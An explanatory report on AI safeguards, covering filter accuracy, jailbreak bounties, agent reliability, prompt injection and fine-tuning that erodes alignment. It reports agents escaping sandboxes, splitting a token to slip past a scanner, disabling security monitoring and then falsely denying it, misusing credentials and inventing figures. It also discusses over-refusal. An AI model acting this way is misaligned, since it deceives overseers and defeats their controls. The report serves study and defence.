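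### Why most flags can be wrong

Three numbers describe a filter's accuracy:

- **Recall** is the share of harmful requests that the filter flags.
- **False-positive rate** is the share of harmless requests that it flags.
- **Precision** is the share of its flags that are right.

Suppose a product receives 1 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter has 95% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate. It catches 95 of the harmful requests. It also flags 0.5% of the other 999,900, which is about 5,000. Precision is therefore

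95 ÷ (95 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9%.

The filter classifies 99.5% of all requests correctly, but more than 98 of every 100 flags are wrong. Lowering the false-positive rate would raise precision a great deal, while improving recall would barely change it. A filter that caught 99 of the 100 harmful requests would still have a precision of 1.9%.

| False-positive rate | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
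|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.05% | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| 0.005% | 95 | 50 | 66% |

A cascade is one way to get from the top row to the middle one. Suppose a probe escalates 99% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, and the classifier behind it then flags 96% of the harmful requests it receives and 1% of the harmless ones. Recall is 0.99 × 0.96, or about 95%, and the false-positive rate is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%. The classifier can't correct the probe's misses, so the developer has to set the probe to err toward escalating.

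Low precision limits how a company can reasonably respond to a flag. If most flags are wrong, switching to a weaker model may be tolerable, but closing the user's account would not be.

A developer can measure a filter's false-positive rate more easily than its recall. Almost all real traffic is harmless, so the share of requests that the filter flags in production is roughly an upper limit on its false-positive rate. Measuring recall would also require knowing which harmful requests got through, and nobody has a list of those. Published recall figures come from test attacks, and real attacks may differ.

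### What Anthropic's filters have achieved

The most detailed published evidence on production filters comes from Anthropic, which built the filters it tested. Sharma and colleagues began with a prototype and offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on the great majority of dangerous questions in a field. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours in total. They submitted 113 reports, but none described a method that got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which is too much for a commercial product.

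A revised version, limited to chemical weapons, was far more practical. It blocked 95% of test attacks, against 14% for the same model without filters. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, and the system needed 23.7% more computing power. However, the 95% figure comes from automated tests, and the 3,000 hours of human testing were on the impractical prototype. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also reports that a bug bounty on the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

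Cunningham and colleagues then compared four designs. Their testers tried to get answers to eight dangerous questions. An attack counted as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of them that were at least half as detailed as the unguarded model's.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
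| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the drop in the extra computing the filter needs. Anthropic puts it at roughly 1% for the final system, so computing is no longer much of a reason to leave such a filter out.

The new system refused 0.05% of queries, about a third less than the 0.073% that the older design refused when the researchers rebuilt it for this comparison. Anthropic reports a larger drop of 87% because it compares the new system with the 2025 figure of 0.38%.

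The robustness figures rest on very few successful attacks. At the two-classifier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between one and two high-risk attacks, so finding one suggests that the saving in cost did not make protection much worse, but does not show that the probe made the system safer. Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier design, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

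The final system's refusal rate comes from a month-long "shadow deployment" that began on 1 December 2025, in which the filter scored real requests without affecting what users received. This is stronger evidence about false positives than a fixed test set because it includes whatever people actually ask.

### Fable 5 and the safety margin

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with much stronger skills in cybersecurity and biology, and set its filters far more cautiously. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. An outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

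Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company sets the filter's threshold with a "safety margin", so the filter also blocks many requests that are probably harmless. An attacker who gets slightly past the filter then usually reaches only the harmless material in that margin.

Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and three days after the launch the US government placed export controls on the model. Anthropic suspended access for everyone. It argued that the bypass had reached only the margin, because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July. The new filter also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

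In this episode, filters let Anthropic repair a specific weakness in under three weeks without retraining Fable 5, but the repair inconvenienced ordinary programmers. The episode also showed that it is hard to judge danger from a report of a "jailbreak" alone. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale based on how much an attacker gains, how many tasks the method works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it.

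Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, accepting that this would frustrate legitimate users. The company then rewrote the rules with expert advice and retrained the filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model as a result. Much of the early over-refusal was evidently avoidable with a few more weeks' work. But the post doesn't give the fallback rate before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell how many harmless questions still go to the weaker model.

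### Measuring over-refusal

Over-refusal rates are easy to misread because they have different denominators. The 0.05% in the 2026 study is a share of queries, the 0.38 points in the 2025 study is a share of conversations, and the 5% for Fable 5 is a share of sessions, each of which may contain many queries. A user who sends 1,000 harmless queries at a false-positive rate of 0.05% has about a 39% chance of at least one wrongful block, if blocks occur at random.

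False positives are concentrated among people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. Sharma and colleagues found that their chemical-weapons filter increased false positives more on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic. A filter can therefore block few harmless requests on average and still hinder chemists. A useful test needs a random sample of real traffic, to measure the overall false-positive rate, and separate sets of harmless questions from the fields where legitimate work most resembles misuse.

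Over-refusal can come from a model's training as well as from filters. In 2025 Anthropic reported a 45% reduction in unnecessary refusals for Claude 3.7 Sonnet after it changed how the model handled ambiguous requests. Comparing results with the filter on and off would show whether to fix the filter or the model, but a customer who can't switch the filter off sees only the combined refusals. Fallbacks to a weaker model make over-refusals even harder to count, because the user still gets an answer and a test that looks for refusals may record a success.

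Refusals are also a poor measure of safety. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide and self-harm. The model would score well on a test that rewards refusal, but it would fail to support the person or direct them to human help. Anthropic recommends measuring compliance with harmful requests and rejection of harmless ones together. It says that in its own self-harm tests, which measure both, recent Claude models refused between 0 and 0.075% of harmless requests.

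### What a working filter still lets through

Many of the failures that reach customers contain none of the content that filters are meant to detect.

A flattering answer is one example. If a model praises a flawed business plan, a filter for weapons content correctly gives the reply a low score, because nothing in it belongs to a restricted category. The same is true when the airline's support chat states the wrong refund policy. To catch that error, a checker would need the correct policy and the customer's booking, so it would be a different tool from a misuse filter. Even a perfect filter for weapons content would not have blocked OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025.

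Someone could divide a dangerous project into ordinary technical questions, each harmless on its own, and ask them in separate conversations or from separate accounts. A filter that scores one conversation at a time would find nothing to flag. Detecting the pattern means keeping records and searching across them, which is partly why Anthropic now requires 30 days' retention of all traffic on Fable 5 and models of similar capability. Business customers can't opt out, so this protection reduces privacy.

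In other cases, the same words are harmless from one person and harmful from another. Security professionals break into systems with the owner's permission, using many of the techniques that criminals use. Anthropic says the legitimate work differs in who does it and under what authorisation. Similarly, in biology, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Changing a filter's threshold can't separate these cases, because the text doesn't show who is asking or whether they are authorised. A developer can block everyone, allow everyone, or check identities, as Anthropic does with programmes that give verified security and life-science organisations fewer restrictions.

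Agents can also take harmful actions through text that looks ordinary. A tool call that cancels booking 4417 looks the same whether or not the customer asked for the cancellation. An unwanted cancellation can result from a simple error or from prompt injection, in which text that the agent reads contains hidden instructions. Monitoring has to follow the whole task to catch such harm. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI is expanding monitoring that tracks a model's reasoning and use of tools.

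Finally, filters offer less protection against threats that need only a small amount of guidance, as Anthropic acknowledged about its own protection in a report on its safeguards. A filter that blocks 95% of attempts is a serious obstacle to someone who needs a hundred correct answers, but much less of one to someone who needs a single answer and can keep trying.

### Why use several layers?

The benefit of combining safeguards depends on how much their misses overlap. If two safeguards each miss 5% of attacks and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If they miss exactly the same attacks, together they still miss 5%.

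There is some direct evidence that different designs fail differently. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempted attacks, their probe's scores correlated less with those of a separate classifier than the scores of two separate classifiers did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, although the probe takes almost no compute to run. Layers that use other information probably help more. Anthropic combines its filters with safety training, limits on who gets access, and later analysis of stored traffic, which can reveal patterns that no single conversation contains.

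Layers can also make a successful attack less useful. Two methods that got past the older filters cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. Someone using those methods might not be able to tell which answers were wrong. The loss varied a good deal between methods, so the researchers expect attackers to find some that lower the score less.

The main objection to adding layers is that wrongful blocks accumulate too. Two filters that each block 0.5% of harmless requests will together block up to 1%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. A cascade avoids this by refusing a request only when both filters flag it, but it lets through any harmful request that its less compute-intensive first filter misses.

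## What changes when the model acts through tools?

A user can ignore a chat assistant's bad answer, but an agent's mistakes take effect at once because its tool calls delete files, publish text and spend money. An agent also makes many more decisions per request than a chat assistant, and its user sees few of them. The reward models and filters discussed so far mostly evaluate one response or one exchange, so they can easily miss a failure that develops over twenty steps.

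### Why approving each step is not enough

Take the airline whose refund function rejects any amount above $100. A traveller asks for $270, and the agent issues three refunds of $90. Every call passes, because the code compares each refund with the limit separately:

r₁ ≤ 100, r₂ ≤ 100, r₃ ≤ 100.

What the airline wanted was a limit on the total:

r₁ + r₂ + r₃ ≤ 100.

The airline can fix this in ordinary code by keeping a running total for each booking, but most rules about sequences of tool calls are harder to write down. An agent may have a good reason to read a customer's file and a good reason to send an email, but no reason to email the contents of that file to a stranger. Whether the email is acceptable depends on what the agent read earlier and on why someone gave it access. Nobody can check every sequence in advance, either. An agent that chooses among 10 tools at each of 20 steps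 has 10²⁰ possible sequences, not counting the values it passes to each tool.

Judging an agent only by its final result can miss unacceptable actions. A traveller may get the right refund from an agent that used an employee's password to issue it. A grader can also mark a good result as a failure. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight-booking problem in τ2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, after it found a loophole in the booking policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer. Anthropic counts this as a creative solution, though an airline might prefer an agent that doesn't look for loopholes in its policies.

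Agents go wrong in at least three ways that need different remedies. An agent can misread the scope of an instruction, for example by cancelling a whole trip when the traveller meant one flight. It can exceed its permission to finish a task, as with the employee's password. Or it can obey an outsider's instruction, such as one hidden in an uploaded receipt to send the refund to a different bank account. Clearer instructions should reduce misreadings, but they do much less to stop an agent that understands a limit and works around it. If an attacker wrote the instruction, clearer wording from the user may not help at all.

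### How small error rates add up

Long tasks are also less reliable than short ones, even when every step is individually very reliable. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a task has 100 steps, the chance that it gets all of them right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
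| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

When a task has ten times as many steps, the error rate per step has to fall about tenfold to keep the task's success rate the same.

These figures hold only if errors are independent and a single error ruins the task. Agents often notice and repair their mistakes. An agent that repaired half of its errors would complete 100 steps successfully about 61% of the time. But errors can also make later errors more likely, because the agent builds on its earlier work. A 99% success rate per step, measured on short tasks, may therefore overstate reliability at the eightieth step of a long one.

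The same arithmetic applies to an agent that repeats a whole task. If it has a 90% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, or 43%.

That figure also holds only if the agent is equally reliable on every task. The support agent described earlier, which handles nine kinds of request perfectly and always fails on the tenth, has the same 90% average but would pass 90% of its tasks eight times in a row. Testers can distinguish the two agents only by running each task more than once.

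Anthropic calls this measure pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, and recommends it for agents that deal with customers. τ-bench and its successor τ2-bench are well suited to it. One model plays a customer with a retail or airline request, the agent tries to handle it, and the tester can repeat the request as often as needed. A deployer can learn little about consistency from a single average score on these benchmarks unless the developer also publishes the results over repeated attempts.

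### The long-running model that OpenAI paused

An agent can do its work competently and still do something its user would have forbidden, a problem this arithmetic does not cover. The most detailed account of that problem is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). It describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored internal use, the model behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it.

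In one incident, the model found a significant improvement while working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark in which entrants train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which tell entrants to submit their results publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model was running in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to block outside access. Earlier models had given up at this barrier, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and published the result.

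OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record entries, which cut the number of steps from 3,030 to 2,890, cite the model's work. The disclosure happened to help the other entrants, but if it had revealed a customer's trade secret, OpenAI could not have taken it back.

The incident combines two of the failures described above. The model put a web page's instructions ahead of its user's, although nobody had written the page to deceive it. It then bypassed a restriction to comply with the page.

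In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to the problem it was working on, and it tried to recover them from the system that ran the evaluation. A scanner blocked its first attempt after detecting an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and had its program reassemble them while running, so the complete token never appeared in the text the scanner read.

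According to OpenAI, most safety controls for assistants check individual actions, blocking forbidden ones and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. Over hours or days of work, each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something the user would never have approved. A persistent model also has many chances to find what a control fails to detect.

That explanation only partly fits the token case. The model openly wrote, in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get around the scanner. Part of the problem was that the scanner looked for one narrow pattern. A better check on single actions would also have helped, because reading just one of those comments could have been enough to stop the model.

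OpenAI made several changes before it restored access. It wrote new tests based on the incidents, and found that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in real use. It also found that its models were worse at retaining instructions during long runs, and that training the model to retain them kept it aligned for longer. This suggests that some of the apparent disobedience was closer to forgetting, which is easier to fix. OpenAI also added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory (the full series of actions so far) and can pause the session and alert the user. If the alarm is false, the user can let the work continue.

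OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reported that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, but gave no rates. It judged all the misses to be low severity. The model didn't always repeat its original behaviour in the replays, which makes the comparison less exact.

The label "low severity" seems too mild for at least one of the misses. When some commands stopped responding, the model ran another that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out before it took effect, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a safeguard kept the harm low.

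The commentator thezvi praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing what happened, but thought the company had not grasped how serious it was. He thinks people have grown used to misaligned models and respond only when the misalignment interferes with a planned deployment. OpenAI could reply that it restored only limited access and had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. But a few weeks of limited use is a short record for a model whose distinctive failures appear only in long runs.

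The tests based on incidents are useful because they check for failures that people have already seen, but this also means they can't cover new ones. OpenAI has continued to add to its tests, and says those for GPT-6.2 check whether agents bypass explicit denials, conceal obstacles from users, exceed their permissions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents.

OpenAI now also tests GPT-6 Astra and similar models before internal use, with an alignment evaluation that can block that use. It monitors their full trajectories, including their reasoning. This is a sensible response to the July account, because an agent with access to a company's own systems can do damage before customers use it.

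### Misreading the scope of an instruction

On 3 October 2026, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol disabled automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*, a staff member had asked it to create evaluation tasks from employee feedback collected through Slack and told it not to send any messages about the task. The agent later used that instruction as a reason to stop the alerts.

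The staff member presumably wanted to avoid bothering colleagues. The instruction "don't send messages" limited what the agent itself could send. It did not authorize the agent to change what another system sent, even if a very literal reading could count a security alert as a message. A human assistant who switched off the fire alarm after being asked to keep quiet would have made the same mistake.

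Three days later OpenAI discovered a similar case. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that an agent moving a program to a new system removed the program's monitoring to make the result match a reference version. The agent then falsely told the user that it had not removed the monitoring. Anyone relying on the agent's final report would have believed that the monitoring was still running, so a test for this failure has to inspect the system's settings after the agent finishes.

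In both cases, the agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards before weakening them. They recognized what the monitoring was for, but treated routine coding instructions as permission to remove it. OpenAI suggests this may be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pursues its task too single-mindedly without trying to escape oversight. But the company says it has no satisfying explanation yet, and it is building tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring. The false statement in the second case makes the benign reading harder to accept, at least for that agent.

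Under either reading, the agent's permissions should not extend to the monitor's settings, because a monitor can't protect against an agent that can switch it off. OpenAI says it is making its monitoring harder for models to disable.

### Exceeding permission to finish a task

Anthropic has measured how often its models use resources without permission. Its Siren evaluation gives an agent a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and leaves bait outside the permitted area, such as a file that would help it finish the task. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) gives the misuse rates Anthropic published in November. Earlier that month, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported results from a very similar test with more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the model could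 solve only by escaping the sandbox.

| Model | Used off-limits credentials or files, 1,800 scenarios | Misuse in Siren |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6–1.6% |

The two columns probably differ because of the scenarios or the rules for counting misuse, but both show a large drop from Mythos 5.1 to the newer models. This is some of the best evidence that developers can train agents to respect limits, since the newest model is also among the most capable. The rates don't estimate how often misuse happens in everyday work, because the models ran without the protections in Anthropic's products and in situations designed to tempt them. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than earlier Claude models that it was being tested, which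 Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Stating the sandbox's rules reduced the number of attempts to go beyond it. Some agents therefore seem to cross a boundary because their instructions don't specify it, and deployers can easily address that in the system prompt. But OpenAI's long-running model kept working around a restriction that was already in its context, which shows that a rule in the prompt is not sufficient.

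Similar behaviour has occurred outside artificial tests. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) describes a system that was answering a routine question when it found a programming key online and used it without permission. When it still couldn't find the figures it needed, it made them up. Another model solved a problem correctly with code but had also been asked to cite a web source, so it uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that. Both agents seem to have put the literal request ahead of permission or honesty.

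Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes comparable cases from October. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world effect. Engadget reports that OpenAI has also disclosed incidents in which its agents hacked into or interfered with US government websites.

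According to Exame, Anthropic warns in its documentation that permission to connect to a website covers the whole site, not just the operation the company has in mind. An agent that can reach a government portal to look up a rule may also be able to submit an application there, unless the deployer blocks submissions separately.

The same documentation states that a model's behaviour is not a security control. Anthropic recommends limiting which files an agent can open and which sites it can reach, and enforcing those limits in the infrastructure. The alternative is to ask the user to approve each sensitive action, but people who receive constant requests start approving them without much thought. Firm limits also let the agent work with fewer interruptions.

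Exceeding permission has also become a reason to withhold a model. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, shortly before its planned release. Mesazhi attributed the decision to the model's tendency to go outside its set scope in tests, while Engadget says it reportedly showed more deception than its predecessors. Both could be true, since an agent that exceeds its permission has something to hide from its user. Either way, OpenAI acted on a warning from its own tests, which it had failed to do with the sycophantic update of April 2025. But withholding Astra did not remove the problem from the models customers were using, since the agents that disabled monitoring in October were running on models that OpenAI had already released.

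Tests of dangerous skills can cause harm if the agent escapes the test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The breach showed that testers can't assume a sandbox will contain a model with the skills they are measuring, and that they need to monitor the test while it runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that the company then reviewed its own test records and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

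### Obeying an outsider's text

Prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions hidden in material it reads, can happen to an innocent user. A traveller might upload a hotel receipt containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to reveal the traveller's passport number to whoever sent the receipt.

The attack is possible because the model's input has no hard barrier between instructions and information. Training only teaches the model to give outside material less authority. The model also can't ignore every instruction in outside material, because a programmer who asks an agent to install software wants it to follow the installation guide. The agent has to judge which instructions its user would want it to follow, and the speedrun incident shows that it can judge wrongly even when nobody is attacking it.

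OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use on people. An injected instruction may look like a plausible request from a colleague, without the strange wording that a filter could learn to recognise. A checker would then have to determine whether the request is genuine, which may be impossible from the text alone.

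OpenAI's tests of its GPT-5.6 models give some recent rates. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes an update to the system card in August 2026. OpenAI used GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models, to generate direct attacks, in which the user tries to override instructions of higher authority. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of these. In the indirect tests, the malicious instructions arrived through a tool, as they would in an email, a web page or a code repository. Average success rates for the attacker were much higher:

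| Model | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% |

These rates measure how often attempts succeeded in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in a real product. A real breach also requires that the attacker's text reach the agent, that the agent have access to something valuable, and that no other control stop the attack. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 18 attempts. Attempts against the same agent are probably not independent, so the number needed for an even chance could be much larger or smaller.

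Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, says the model performed similarly to or better than Claude Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it reports. Anthropic ran its agent safety tests without the additional safeguards used in production. These tests show how much resistance comes from the model itself, which matters to API customers who build their own safeguards. They don't measure the risk to people using Anthropic's own products.

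Results from different companies are hard to compare because they use different tests. VentureBeat found that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 with a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, an attack tool called Shade, and 129 browser environments of its own. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 with an internal evaluation of connectors, the links between a model and outside services. If one company reports that 1% of attacks succeed and another reports 4%, the first may have a more resistant model or may have used weaker attacks.

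Willison (2026) reports that in a public challenge, people made 6,000 attempts to extract a secret by emailing a test assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, and none succeeded. He takes this as a sign that developers' training against injection is working. The result deserves some weight because the attackers were free to choose their own wording. But the assistant's prompt told it never to run commands, reveal credentials or send data to outside addresses because of anything in an email. Many useful assistants can't have such strict rules, since their job is to act on emails. An assistant that books meetings clients request by email has to take some instructions from outsiders, so its deployer would need to test whether it can tell those requests from attacks.

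## How can the surrounding software change a model that passed its tests?

A developer tests a model in one arrangement of software, and deployers then run it in many others. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the probability of a response as

p(a | [s, u]; θ),

where a is the response, s the system prompt, u the user's input and θ the model's weights. A deployer's new prompt changes s. Memory and retrieved documents in effect add to u, and further training alters θ. Even when all three match the test exactly, the serving software can calculate p wrongly or make a mistake when it picks tokens.

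### One model, many customers

An airline, a school and a law firm can share one model because each writes its own system prompt. In OpenAI's chain of command, the developer's fixed rules come first, then the deployer's instructions, then the user's, and text in documents and tool results has no authority of its own. If the airline's prompt limits the assistant to travel and a traveller asks for a poem about his cat, the model should decline. If he asks for an answer in Spanish and no higher instruction covers that request, the model should follow his choice.

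The ranking determines which instruction takes priority, but the model still has to interpret that instruction. If a traveller mentions chest pains in the travel-only chat, the model should presumably still advise calling an ambulance, but the prompt doesn't mention emergencies, so the model has to infer what the airline would want.

Ranking instructions also increases the effect of a deployer's mistakes, because a model that has learned to put the system prompt above the user will tend to follow a bad instruction there as readily as a good one.

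### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X when users tag it. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code upstream of the bot and accidentally added retired instructions to its prompt. The underlying model stayed the same. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that Grok then posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". The update ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

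xAI's engineers looked for the cause by ablation, which means removing parts of the prompt to see what changes. They blamed three lines. One told Grok to tell it like it is, without fear of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand a post's tone and context and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement above its "core values" and to reinforce whatever hate speech a thread already contained.

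None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, so a reviewer could easily have approved them. xAI said that before a release it normally tests the model alone, then the assembled bot, including its prompt. Testing the intended prompt could not have revealed the effect of other instructions that later code added to it.

The historian Angus Johnston disputed xAI's explanation, calling the idea that users had manipulated Grok "easily falsified", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references appeared without any prompting. The timing supports xAI's account of the trigger, but an instruction to match the tone of a thread can't by itself explain hateful replies in threads that weren't hateful. Another company's model might have responded differently to the same three lines.

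Users discovered an earlier Grok fault because xAI lets them read the bot's prompts. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 users found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the line. Publishing the prompt helps users catch such changes, but it might not have exposed the July fault, because the extra instructions came from other code.

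### A prompt line that passed weeks of testing

Prompt changes can also cause damage too small for routine tests to detect. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one such change to Claude Code, the company's programming agent. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to make the new Claude Opus 4.7 less wordy, limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline.

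After users complained about quality, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. In one test, the instruction limiting words lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April. Anthropic says that wordiness makes Opus 4.7 smarter on hard problems, so the limit may also have reduced useful thinking.

A drop this small is hard to see. If a model passes 80% of tasks on average, its measured pass rate on 100 independent tasks has a standard error of

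√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

That variation could easily hide a real drop of 3 points. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt.

### How fine-tuning can undo refusals

Some deployers also fine-tune a model on their own examples. Fine-tuning affects fewer products than prompting does, but it changes the weights that alignment training shaped.

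Fine-tuning looks for the change in weights, Δθ, that minimises

Σ −log p(aᵢ | [sᵢ, uᵢ]; θ + Δθ),

where the sum runs over the customer's examples. The total falls as the model gives the customer's preferred answers a higher probability. Unlike the usual RLHF objective, this formula has no penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so training can weaken a refusal at no cost if the customer's examples never call for one.

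In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, which the industry has long since replaced, on three kinds of data. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the answers. Training on ten openly harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's API, made GPT-3.5 Turbo follow nearly any harmful instruction. Ten examples with no toxic content, written to make the model put obedience first, had much the same effect.

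Fine-tuning on ordinary datasets of helpful answers also weakened refusals, though less. The researchers suggest that the model may lose some of its safety training, or that training it to be more helpful may conflict with training it to be harmless. They say a company is likely to be affected if it fine-tunes a model to tutor high-school students and assumes the original alignment will remain intact.

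### Emergent misalignment

Lost refusals matter mainly when someone asks for something harmful, but fine-tuning can cause what researchers call emergent misalignment, which also affects people who ask harmless questions. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant supplied insecure code without comment. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also asserted that AIs should enslave humans and gave violent advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

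Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it for a purpose such as teaching. The researchers therefore suspect that the model learns from the assistant's apparent intent. An assistant that secretly plants security holes behaves like a malicious character, and the model may act like that character on other subjects too.

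The insecure-code models typically still refused openly harmful requests, so a deployer that checked only refusals after fine-tuning would probably have concluded that they were safe.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers measure it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the original team chose its eight questions after seeing which gave interesting answers. The rate was 20% on those questions but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) replaced the single rate with 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. Across eight open models and 13 datasets, it found that models with similar overall rates had sometimes got worse in quite different ways.

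Whether training misaligns a model depends on both the model's size and the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both runs. Both have more than 200 billion weights. But smaller models are not necessarily safe. Betley and colleagues cite research in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations misaligned models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, at rates of up to 40%.

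Better early training may not help either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested four models pretrained on different collections of text, one of which was weighted towards examples of well-behaved AI. Some started with much lower misalignment rates than others, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets.

### Can a deployer avoid it?

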